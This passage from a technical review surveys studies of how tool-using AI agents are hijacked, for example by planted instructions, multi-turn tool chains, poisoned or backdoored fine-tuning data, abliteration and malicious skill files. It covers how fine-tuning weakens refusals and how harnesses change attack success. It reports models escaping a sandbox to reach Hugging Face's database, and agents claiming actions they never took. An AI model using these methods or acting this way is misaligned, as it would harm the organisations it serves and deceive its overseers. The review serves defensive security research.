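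The success rate was much lower on real tool servers. In a test of GPT-4.1 on 32 tasks, the attacker could see only the tool descriptions and had to discover everything else by using the tools. Attacks succeeded 35.5% of the time with a prepared chain and 12.5% of the time when the attacker improvised. This setup is closer to the help desk, where an ordinary employee may not know which tools the agent has.

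A known jailbreak would add little to most of these attacks, because the models refused the final request in only about 1% of cases. A system prompt that told the model to weigh the harms and benefits of the whole conversation reduced GPT-4.1's rate after one message from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate was back up to 86.7% by the third message. With the same system prompt, the final rates for three of the open-weight models were 80 to 86%. The models could therefore recognize some harmful sequences when told to look for them, but not reliably.

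### Two successes in 132 runs

In *Kill-Chain Canaries* (2026), Wang and Zhang found almost no successful privilege escalation. In March 2026, they planted instructions in material that agents read while working on a legitimate task. In one scenario, the instructions told the agent to call a tool that raises its privileges and then take an action that required them. The attack succeeded in 2 of 132 runs across five models, once in 28 runs with DeepSeek Chat v3 and once in 36 with GPT-5-mini.

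GPT-4o-mini never completed the privilege-escalation attack, but it followed the planted instructions in every run of the other three scenarios. DeepSeek followed instructions planted in a tool result in all 8 runs, but ignored those planted in stored memory in all 24. The two Claude models resisted the planted instructions in every scenario. Wang and Zhang think the privilege-escalation attack mostly failed because its two-step instruction was openly hostile, not because the models resist privilege escalation in general. GPT-4o-mini's results support that explanation.

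Zhang, Fu and colleagues also used planted text in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), but their attacks succeeded 84.80% of the time. They connected four models to 122 real tools, including ones for cloud servers, databases and email, and gave each of their 50 malicious requests a plausible reason. The attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v3 85.8% of the time when it chose its tools one step at a time and 87.8% when it planned the work first. Planted text alone therefore can't explain why Wang and Zhang's attack did so badly.

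Zhang and colleagues mostly asked agents to misuse rights they already held, while Wang and Zhang planted text that openly told the agent to get more rights. A model can easily recognize a request for more rights as suspicious, but an attacker at the help desk has little reason to make one, because the service account can already reset passwords and change groups.

Scoring may explain some of the difference between the 2-in-132 result and the others. Wang and Zhang put a unique code in the planted text and counted a success only when that code appeared in an outgoing tool call. An agent that raised its privileges and then stopped would have counted as a failed attack. In STAC, by contrast, the attacker spoke to the agent directly, could adapt after each reply, and started with every earlier step already done.

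None of these rates can substitute for the help desk's own. Matsuoka warns against assuming that success rates carry over from one experiment to another, or that evidence for each part of an attack proves that the whole attack works. The studies do suggest that an employee would succeed more often with a request that sounds like routine work than with one that openly asks for more privileges.

### How far open-weight models get on long chains

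In STAC, the attacker planned the chain of tool calls and the agent only had to carry it out. An agent needs much more ability to plan such a chain itself, and recent open-weight models have some of that ability.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested two open-weight models on a simulated attack on a corporate network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The most capable US models, which are closed, averaged 28.5 steps with their system-level safeguards switched off.

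Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

TechInformed explains that the steps mostly have to happen in order, and that the later ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean that Kimi K3 did half the work. For the same reason, nobody can turn the average into a reliable success rate per step. If every step were equally hard, a model that averaged 17 steps would complete the attack about a quarter of the time. Kimi K3 completed it less often, which fits with the later steps being harder, but ten attempts are too few to be sure.

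The conditions also favored the attacker. The evaluators gave the models access to the network and told them to attack it. The network had a deliberate path through it and no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. The test therefore measures what a model can do when directed to attack, not how easily an outsider could hijack an agent built on it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face isn't evidence of either. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that OpenAI's own models carried it out during an internal test, with no open-weight attacker and no jailbreak by an outsider.

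The help-desk chain is far shorter than the network attack, and its steps need no specialist knowledge. A model like Kimi K3 could probably carry them out with little trouble. Many companies run much smaller models, however, and researchers at TU Wien have tested what those can do on Linux. Their benchmark has 12 machines, each with a planted weakness. On each machine, the agent starts with an ordinary user account and has to gain root, the account with full control.

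In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026), Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each initially solved 8% of the cases. With a better harness and a hint about where to look, both solved 67%, the same as GPT-4o with hints alone, and Llama-3.1 70B solved 83%. A case counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded, so one that a model solved in a third of its runs would count about 70% of the time.

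Without the hints, the better harness raised the two small models only to 17%, and Probst and colleagues conclude that finding a weakness is harder for these models than exploiting it. Refusals were hardly an obstacle, because only Llama-3.1 8B refused any tasks, and the researchers replaced it with a publicly available version already trained not to refuse.

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark but measured the success rate over ten runs of each case, without hints. The table shows how often each model gained root within 20 rounds, where a round is one model response and any tool calls it makes.

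| Model | Gained root within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on successful examples | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, then trained further by trial and error | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

After training that cost about $121, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card came close to one of the best closed models. It failed only on the one type of weakness that the researchers had deliberately left out of its training, which it exploited in two of ten runs. DeepSeek's low figure is partly due to the limit on rounds, since it reached 92.5% within 60 rounds.

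The help-desk agent has no command line, so it couldn't attempt any of this. If the engineers gave it one for troubleshooting, they would add new rules to its graph. On a server with a weakness like those in the benchmark, permission to run commands as an ordinary user could then lead to full control of the machine.

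## How fine-tuning changes the risk

Normann and colleagues trained their small model specifically to gain root. The help desk's engineers only want theirs to handle tickets well, but training it on old tickets can still change how much an attacker could do with it. The upstream model's weaknesses may remain after training, as most of the stronger jailbreaks did in Tan and colleagues' tests. Training may also weaken the model's refusals, so that an attacker no longer needs a jailbreak, or make the model better at chaining tool calls, including harmful ones. With suitable examples, training can instead make the model less willing to make harmful calls.

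A single round of training can have several of these effects, and an attack success rate doesn't separate them. If the rate rises after fine-tuning, the agent may be refusing less often or failing less often at the tasks it attempts. Engineers can try to restore lost refusals with more training. If the problem is greater skill, they have to limit the agent's permissions, because it makes no sense to make the agent worse at its job.

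### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning usually works by showing the model a request x with an example answer, made up of tokens y_1, y_2, ..., y_T. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_{t−1})

where the sum runs over all T tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the request and the earlier tokens. Reducing L makes the example answers more probable.

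In the help desk's old tickets, nearly every answer carries out the request, so it begins with a tool call. Training on them makes the model more likely to begin with a tool call and, since the probabilities of all possible beginnings add up to 1, less likely to begin with a refusal. This can happen even if none of the tickets contains anything harmful, because the data lacks requests that the model should refuse, which would offset the change.

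Suppose the upstream model begins its answer to an improper request with a refusal 90% of the time and with a tool call 10% of the time. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a tool call over a refusal by 20, the ratio of refusals to tool calls goes from 90:10 to 90:200, and the model refuses only 31% of the time.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that training Llama-3.1 8B on ordinary web tasks made its first few tokens much more likely to start an action. Before fine-tuning, all of its refusals on a set of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". When the researchers forced the fine-tuned agent to begin its replies with "I can't", the share of harmful web tasks it completed fell from 76.2% to zero.

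The same opening had less effect on harmful coding tasks, reducing completions from 63.4% to 48.1%. It also reduced success on ordinary web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3% and on ordinary coding tasks from 84.3% to 46.8%.

Harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals this much. Tan and colleagues' models still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests after training on general instructions, programming or mathematics. But in *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on mathematics problems, after which it complied with 34 to 39% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) used the same mathematics dataset but different harmful requests, and a model of the same type complied with 12.3%. Their other four models complied with 10.7 to 29.0%. Before fine-tuning, all five had complied with less than 9%.

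The studies used different training settings and judges, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Checking the help desk's tickets for harmful content isn't enough. The engineers also have to retest the model's refusals after each round of training.

### Training on agent tasks

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They made one version of each for web browsing and another for writing code, using public datasets of ordinary tasks. They also trained two closed models on the coding data.

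The researchers measured the agents' skill with two existing benchmarks, one of tasks on realistic websites and one of simulated household chores that the agent completes by writing code. To test whether agents would carry out harmful web tasks, they built WebDojo, a set of imitation websites where the agent might be asked to buy illegal goods or post abuse. For harmful code, they used RedCode-Exec, whose tasks include deleting critical system files. The table shows each result before and after fine-tuning.

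| Model | Type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed (ASR) | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
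| GLM-4 9B | Code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

All of the models completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues highlight a 28% rise in ASR and a 17% fall in refusals on RedCode-Exec, which are percentage-point changes for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model. In relative terms, its ASR rose by 55% and its refusals fell by 84%. Qwen's ASR on the same tasks also rose by 28 points, but its refusals fell by only 3 points.

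Much of what the paper calls misalignment looks like improved skill. On the 63 harmful web tasks, GLM went from completing 17 to 34 after fine-tuning, and Qwen from 9 to 36. Fewer refusals can't explain those increases, because refusals also rose, from two to three for GLM and from two to eight for Qwen. Before fine-tuning, both agents had mostly attempted the tasks and failed, or at least had not refused in words that the scoring program recognized.

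Llama shows both effects. Its refusals fell by 15 tasks and its completions rose by 24. If the scoring never counted a task as both refused and completed, the number of tasks it attempted but failed fell by nine.

At the help desk, weaker refusals matter mainly for requests the model would otherwise have declined. Greater skill also helps with password resets that look routine and with every step of a chain.

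Two problems make the exact figures less reliable. The web agent's system prompt included the instruction "try your best not to reject user's demand", which probably kept refusals low both before and after fine-tuning. WebDojo is also small, and the fine-tuned Llama agent's result on it varied by nine tasks between two of the paper's tests. A difference of a few refusals therefore means little, but the rise in harmful completions is too large and consistent for either problem to explain.

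### Choosing how the reply begins

Forcing every reply to start with "I can't" ruins ordinary work, so Hahm and colleagues looked for openings that make the agent refuse harmful tasks but still complete ordinary ones. Their method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), has GPT-4o propose five openings in each of 20 rounds. PING scores each opening as the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes plus the share of harmful tasks it refuses, and uses the best ones to guide the next round. The harness then puts the highest-scoring opening at the start of the agent's replies.

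On average, PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 points for coding agents, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points. With PING, Llama's web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks, but its coding agent refused only 35.6%. The coding agent refused 12.2% with only WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests, and 39.1% with both.

Adding an opening to the agent's response can make it refuse harmful tasks without retraining because the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests. Hahm and colleagues trained a probe to identify these requests from the model's activations, and it responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools" even when the agent did the task. When they instead put the optimized text at the end of the user's request, Llama's web agent refused only 14.3% of harmful tasks.

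PING suits a company that runs its own open-weight model because the company can control how a reply begins, which many providers of closed models don't allow. But the main results count refusals, and for web tasks the scoring program identifies refusals by their wording. A model can write a refusal and still make a tool call, so the help desk would need to check whether PING also reduced the number of improper resets in its directory.

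### Preserving refusals during training

PING repairs the agent after fine-tuning. Asif and Amiri try to prevent the damage. They start from the finding that refusal depends on particular directions in a model's activations, and use a small group of directions instead of one. Before training, they find these directions in the upstream model. They then leave its weights alone and train small edits that change an activation h into a new activation h′. Their method, RefusalGuard, minimizes

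L_task + λ · (average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²)

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, P keeps only the part of a change that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets how heavily the training penalizes that part.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and only the first affects refusal. An edit that changes (5, 2) to (4, 5) moves the first number by −1 and the second by 3. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is (−1)² = 1. The change of 3 adds nothing to the penalty, so the model can use the second number to learn its new task.

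Llama-3.1 8B was trained with different values of the penalty weight λ to measure the penalty's effect. With no penalty, the projection of harmful requests onto the refusal directions weakened by about a third over 1,000 steps, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 7% to 41%. With λ = 0.1, the projection weakened by a tenth and ASR reached 12%, while the score for useful work was 77.2%, against 78.1% without the penalty. Raising λ to 0.5 kept ASR at 7% but reduced the score to 74.9%. Since only the penalty changed, this is good evidence that movement along these directions is part of the cause of the rise in ASR.

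Models fine-tuned with RefusalGuard on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.5 to 7.0%, compared with 33 to 46% for LoRA. They were 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points less accurate than the LoRA models on the task they were trained for. In a harder test, Asif and Amiri trained five models on ten harmful examples. ASR was 68 to 79% with LoRA and 0.8 to 6.7% with RefusalGuard, but the loss of accuracy was larger, at 5.5 to 10.4 points.

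Goel and colleagues use a constraint that tightens when the training data looks dangerous. They call this adaptive regularization. At each step, a classifier or a judge model gives the current batch of examples a risk score s between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes

(1 − β) · L_task + β · L_KL, where β = 0.1 + 0.8s

L_KL measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, usually the model before fine-tuning. When a batch looks harmless, s = 0 and β = 0.1, so the model mostly learns the task. When a batch looks very harmful, s = 1 and β = 0.9, so the model changes little.

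Adaptive regularization worked well against harmful data. After 20 passes through 300 harmful examples, it kept the ASR between 1.7 and 9.1% in all five models, compared with 96 to 97% for ordinary fine-tuning. The results on harmless data were weaker. After training on mathematics, the two Llama models had an ASR of 1.0 and 2.7%, down from 10.7 and 12.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, but Phi-3.5-mini was still at 19.0%, and Qwen2.5 3B improved only from 14.0 to 13.3%. This may be because mathematics problems look harmless, so the formula gives them a low risk score and a loose constraint, even though training on them can weaken refusals. The help desk's tickets would probably get low scores too.

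The measured overhead is modest. Training took the same time with the classifier and 17.5% longer with the judge model. Both versions roughly doubled peak memory, but computing the reference model's outputs in advance limited the increase to 5 to 25%. Goel and colleagues estimate that storing those outputs takes about 74 GB for 300 long examples, so 30,000 tickets of that length would need about 7.4 TB.

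With the constraint, accuracy on mathematics was 2.7 to 4.5 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. But four of the five models were worse at mathematics after training on it than before, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the constraint would stop a model from learning something useful.

Both methods aim to preserve the upstream model's refusals, which is a further drawback for an agent built on a published model because an attacker can study those refusals on his own copy. Neither paper tests whether a jailbreak developed on the upstream model still works after this training. It might work as well as before, or better than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. Both papers also evaluate written answers rather than tool calls, and neither tests refusals based on a requester's lack of authority.

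### Teaching a model to withhold tool calls

*Before Retrieval Begins* describes a small attempt to repair the models through fine-tuning. Nawal and colleagues trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. None of the examples included a tool call. They then repeated their web-page test with harmful requests that weren't in the training data.

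Three models improved and remained useful. The rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo 12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 8B and 19.6 in Llama-3.1 8B, and all three still made the call for 95 to 99% of benign requests. But Llama had initially made the call for about 70% of harmful requests, so it still did so for roughly half of them.

The other four models lost some or all of their ordinary tool use. Llama-3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but its benign calls fell to 80.7%. Granite-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool for benign requests, and Qwen2.5 7B produced strings of repeated tool-call tokens. A help-desk agent in that state would be safe but couldn't reset anyone's password.

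The lack of tool calls in the training data may be the cause. Just as tickets without refusals can teach a model to act on every request, examples without tool calls can teach it to answer every request in words. A better repair set for the help desk would include both proper resets and improper requests for which the model should make no call. Nawal and colleagues recommend comparing training on written refusals, training on the call decision, and a combination of the two. They ran their pilot once on each of seven models, with the same settings and the same read-only tool, so its results are weak evidence about a tool that changes accounts.

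### Abliteration and poisoned training data

Abliteration deliberately removes a model's refusals, which the agents in Hahm and colleagues' study lost by accident. Anyone can publish an abliterated model, so a company might start from one without knowing it, or choose one because it rarely refuses requests. Arditi and colleagues tested abliteration only on written answers, not tool use.

The closest evidence on tool calls comes from an experiment in which Nawal and colleagues removed a different direction from the models' activations. This direction was the average difference in activations between harmful requests and versions in which a neutral action replaced the harmful one. On requests they hadn't used to find it, removing this direction raised harmful calls by 2.0 to 9.5 percentage points in four of the seven models, compared with removing a random direction. The other three showed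 no clear change. Abliteration could therefore increase forbidden calls in some models, but this result isn't enough to estimate any increase in the help desk's model.

To poison a model, an attacker adds harmful examples to its training data or publishes a derived model that he has already trained on such examples. The help desk is exposed to the first method because employees and strangers write the tickets used to train its model.

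Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples is enough to weaken a model's safeguards, and mixing in harmless examples offers little protection. When Goel and colleagues used a set of general instructions with only 1% harmful examples mixed in, ordinary fine-tuning gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 70 to 93%. Adaptive regularization kept the ASR between 2.7 and 5.0%, with little change in the quality of the models' ordinary answers.

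Poisoning can also be conditional. In another test, Goel and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase appeared. After ordinary fine-tuning, ASR was between 2.7 and 8.0% without the phrase, but with the phrase it was above 90% in four of the five models. Without the phrase, the two Qwen models even looked safer than before, since their ASR had fallen from 17 and 19% to about 3%. An engineer who tested a downloaded model's refusals in the usual way could easily conclude that someone had made it safer. Adaptive regularization reduced ASR with the phrase to between 3.7 and 18.0%, but it only helps a company that does the training itself.

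Fine-tuning on harmful examples about one subject can also affect a model's answers on others. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then asked it unrelated questions. A judge model scored how misaligned its answers were, from 0 to 100, and only the worst of three answers to each question counted. The average rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions about images, and the fine-tuned model scored 41.2 on text-only questions.

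Despite the title, the model had no tools and only answered questions. It gave harmful answers to innocent questions, whereas the agents in Hahm and colleagues' study became more willing to do what they were asked. The cause also differed, because the training data in Hahm and colleagues' study was harmless. The scores measure severity, so they can't be compared with an attack success rate.

The study gives another reason to test an agent in the form people will use. With the smallest LoRA setting, the text-only score was 1.2, which looks normal, but the score with images was 39.1. Gulati and Raval also report a sharp rise when only 10% of the training data was harmful, but the score they print for that test is identical to the one for the smallest LoRA setting, so the size of the rise is doubtful. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment more than altering the model's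 activations did, but neither removed it.

The table summarizes the evidence on each kind of change. "Not measured" means only that the studies discussed here didn't measure it.

| Change to the model | Refusals | Tool-call safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on chat data | Nearly unchanged in one study and weaker in two; most of the stronger jailbreaks still work | Not measured | Mathematics accuracy fell in four of five models in one study |
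| Fine-tuning on ordinary agent tasks | Fell in six of eight tests | Harmful tasks completed rose by 9 to 43 points | Ordinary tasks completed rose in seven of eight tests |
| RefusalGuard | Mostly kept | Not measured | 1.7 to 3.7 points less accurate than LoRA after harmless training |
| Adaptive regularization | Mostly kept with harmful data; less reliable with mathematics data | Not measured | 2.7 to 4.5 points more accurate in mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning |
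| Training on written refusals | The target of the training | Harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 points in the three models that kept normal tool use | Ordinary tool use got worse or broke down in the other four |
| Abliteration | Fell sharply | Not measured | Not measured for tool use |
| Poisoned training data | Mostly lost, sometimes only when a secret phrase appears | Not measured | Not measured for tool use |

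## How integration and hosting change the risk

The damage an attacker could do depends partly on how a company deploys its model. The company can run the same weights in a different harness, on a machine that holds more credentials, with a memory that lasts between tasks, or behind a filter that blocks some requests. With a closed model, the provider keeps the weights and supplies some of those filters, but a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to supply them itself. This difference complicates any comparison between the two kinds of model.

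### One model in two harnesses

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to dangerous instructions on a real Linux system instead of a simulated one. In its 117 basic cases, the instructions come directly from the user, with no jailbreak. They include stopping a system service, altering sensitive files and sending login tokens to an outsider. After each conversation, an automated checker inspected the machine to see whether the action had happened, and another program restored the machine so that one test couldn't affect the next. Whether such an instruction is privilege escalation depends on what the user is entitled to do, and the researchers labelled only 10 of the 117 cases that way.

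Six models were run in two harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which differ in how they run tools, apply permissions and load saved instructions. The table shows how often the dangerous action took place.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.5% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.1% | 34.5% |
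| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6% | 46.7% |

Switching harnesses changed a model's rate by 12.4 percentage points on average. The Hermes harness was 20 points worse than the other for Qwen and 24 points better for GPT-5.3-Codex, so neither harness is safer for every model.

GPT-5.3-Codex may have done better in Hermes partly because it more often claimed to have carried out the instruction but had changed nothing. The share of such cases rose from 6% to 16%. Zhang and colleagues point out that four of the six models rank highly on a separate test of ordinary OpenClaw tasks, so a low rate in OpenClaw probably isn't due to lack of skill, but that test doesn't cover Hermes.

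In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal and tested GPT-5.2 on them in two harnesses, OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenClaw. When the user was the attacker, attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time in the Agents SDK and 38.6% in OpenClaw. When a third party planted the attack, the rates were 46.7% and 35.6%. The model completed ordinary tasks almost as often in OpenClaw (78.5%) as in the Agents SDK (80.5%).

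They conclude that the harness matters most for the majority of the agents they tested, but they ran only one model, GPT-5.2, in two harnesses. They had also tuned their attacks against GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK, which could make that harness look worse. Within OpenClaw, the success rate of users' attacks ranged from 28.9% for GPT-5.5 to 59.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a wider gap than between harnesses. The LITMUS results also varied more between models than between harnesses. The help desk's engineers should therefore choose the model and harness together and test the pair.

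The benefit of changing the harness also depended on the type of task. In office workflow tasks, planted attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.1% of the time in the Agents SDK and 26.1% in OpenClaw. In legal tasks, the rates were 66.2% and 65.0%.

The way a harness schedules tool calls may be one reason for the difference. Chen and colleagues often saw agents in the Agents SDK and Google's ADK make a harmful call and then refuse. They suspect that these harnesses run several calls as a batch, which gives the model less chance to reconsider between them, whereas OpenClaw and Claude Code run calls one at a time. Running calls in sequence isn't a complete remedy, since agents in OpenClaw refused in words but completed the dangerous action in 2.9 to 4.8% of cases in LITMUS.

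Those last figures are small enough for scoring errors to matter. Human reviewers checked 351 cases and disagreed with the automated judges in 2.0% of them about what had happened on the machine, and in 4.0% about whether the reply was a refusal or a claim of success. The pattern agrees with the earlier tests of refusals and tool calls, but its exact frequency on a real machine is uncertain.

### The machine the agent runs on

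A flaw in a harness can let a hijacked model do more than the harness's developers intended. ModelScope's MS-Agent framework includes a shell tool, which lets a model run commands on the computer. The CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes CVE-2026-2256, a vulnerability in this tool. The framework checks each command against a list of forbidden patterns before running it, but an attacker can get commands past the list. GCVE's *Command injection vulnerability in ModelScope's ms-agent* (2026) lists versions 1.6.0rc1 and earlier as affected.

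An attack through this flaw has two stages. First, text that the agent reads, such as a document the user wants summarized, has to get the model to request a harmful command. Then the faulty check has to let the command through. Using a model that resists prompt injection makes the first stage harder but doesn't fix the check.

The command runs with whatever privileges the MS-Agent process has. The CERT Coordination Center lists altering system files, stealing data and moving on to other machines among the possible consequences. The damage therefore depends on where the company runs the agent. An attacker might damage only temporary files in an isolated environment with no useful credentials, but might gain control of much of the network if the agent runs on a server that holds an administrator's credentials.

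Suppose the help desk's engineers had built their agent on a framework with a similar flaw. An attacker who could run commands as the agent's process might find the service account's credentials on the machine and use them to change the payroll group directly in the directory, bypassing the harness's approval check. The engineers' graph of what an employee could reach would also be wrong, because they drew it assuming that every action passes through the harness.

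The CERT Coordination Center recommends replacing the list of forbidden commands with a strict list of permitted ones. Developers then only have to list the commands their agent needs, instead of anticipating every dangerous one. The center also recommends isolating the tool and using MS-Agent only with content that is trusted, validated or sanitized. The help desk can't rely on trusted content, since strangers write some of its tickets. The center contacted ModelScope on 15 January 2026, but ModelScope had provided no statement or patch when the notice appeared on 2 March.

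Isolation can have gaps too. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how the security company Check Point tested the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The environment blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn a site's name into an address. Check Point showed that these lookups could carry data out of the environment and commands into it. OpenAI deployed a fix in February 2026, and nobody found evidence of real abuse.

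The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a more serious failure of isolation. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. They then used exposed credentials and further flaws to reach Hugging Face's production database. A sandbox is also software with flaws, and an agent that can run code can look for them.

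### Memory and saved instructions

Stored memory, like instructions planted in a wiki, can make an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. If the agent saves a note based on a malicious ticket, the harness may load that note in a later conversation. The log of the later conversation might then show an improper password reset but not the ticket that caused it.

Memory gives an attacker more chances to use the agent's existing permissions, though it grants no new ones. How often this would work is unclear. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek never followed instructions planted in memory, although it followed the ones in tool results.

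Skill files provide some related evidence. A skill is a file of saved instructions that tells an agent how to do a task, and a harness can load the same file in many conversations. Zhang and colleagues planted skills that falsely claimed the agent was in a test environment or had extra privileges. In the Hermes harness, the planted skills raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of dangerous actions from 46.7% to about 64%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 75.5% to 82–84%.

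When the user made similar claims, saying that the session was an authorized security exercise or a debugging session, Claude's rate instead fell to 0.6% and 1.7%, while DeepSeek's rose to 84.1% and 79.5%. The claims were worded differently in the skills and the user's messages, so the source of the text may not explain the whole contrast. But Claude seems to have treated the user's claim as a warning sign and the skill file as part of its normal instructions. A known jailbreak could therefore make one agent safer and another more dangerous, and its effect could depend on where the text appears.

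Planted skills also worked better than other planted text in the DTap tests. Against GPT-5.4, they succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for attacks planted in the data the agent worked with, such as emails. Leaving skills open to editing is therefore dangerous, but an outsider who can only send email can't alter them directly. He might be able to influence one indirectly if the help-desk agent can write its own skills from old tickets.

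The harness also affects how the model treats ordinary files. When Zhang and colleagues hid instructions in a text file or web page and had the agent retrieve it, Claude's rate rose slightly in OpenClaw but fell to 31–36% in Hermes. The researchers think the two harnesses present outside content to the model differently.

### Safeguards around the model

Engineers can add a safeguard by making the model consider the consequences before it acts. Zhang and colleagues wrote a skill that required the agent to state an action's concrete effect and whether it was harmful, and to refuse if it was. In OpenClaw, the skill reduced dangerous actions from 71.5% to 18.2% of cases with DeepSeek V3.2 and from 40.6% to 10.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models stopped sending information to outsiders, although only ten cases involved that.

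This is a large improvement for a few lines of text, but the researchers report no test of the safeguard on ordinary tasks, so some of the gain may come from the agent refusing legitimate work. Even with the safeguard, the agent sometimes completed the action and then refused in words. For Claude, such responses fell from 3.2% to 2.3% of all cases, but rose from about 8% to 23% of the cases in which the action took place. Someone who monitored only Claude's replies would see far fewer problems but miss a larger share of those that remained.

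At the help desk, considering an action's concrete effect may not be enough. A password reset is harmless when the right person asked for it, so the agent would also have to establish who was asking, which it can't do by reasoning about the reset alone.

The skill still leaves the decision to the model. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor that runs outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks a message before the model sees it or a tool call before the harness runs it. Text that defeats the model's refusals doesn't necessarily defeat a separate classifier. If a is the probability that the model complies with an attack, and c is the share of those cases that the safeguard blocks, the attack succeeds with probability

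p = a(1 − c)

Suppose a model complies with 40% of attacks and its provider's classifier blocks 80% of those. Attacks then succeed 8% of the time. If someone ran the same weights without the classifier, attacks would succeed 40% of the time. An evaluator comparing the two systems would find a fivefold difference in attack success, even though the training was identical.

### CAISI's tests of open-weight models

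In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three open-weight DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

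The factor of 12 doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since it could mean 60% against 5% or 12% against 1%. It also doesn't cleanly compare open and closed weights, because one of the four US models in the evaluation, gpt-oss, is open-weight. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since newer open-weight models can behave quite differently.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators ran agents in a simulated workplace with email, calendars and documents, using 31 publicly available hijacking attacks and four malicious tasks. For each model, they used one set of scenarios to find the best attack for each combination of malicious task and place to plant the attack text, then tested that attack on a separate set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

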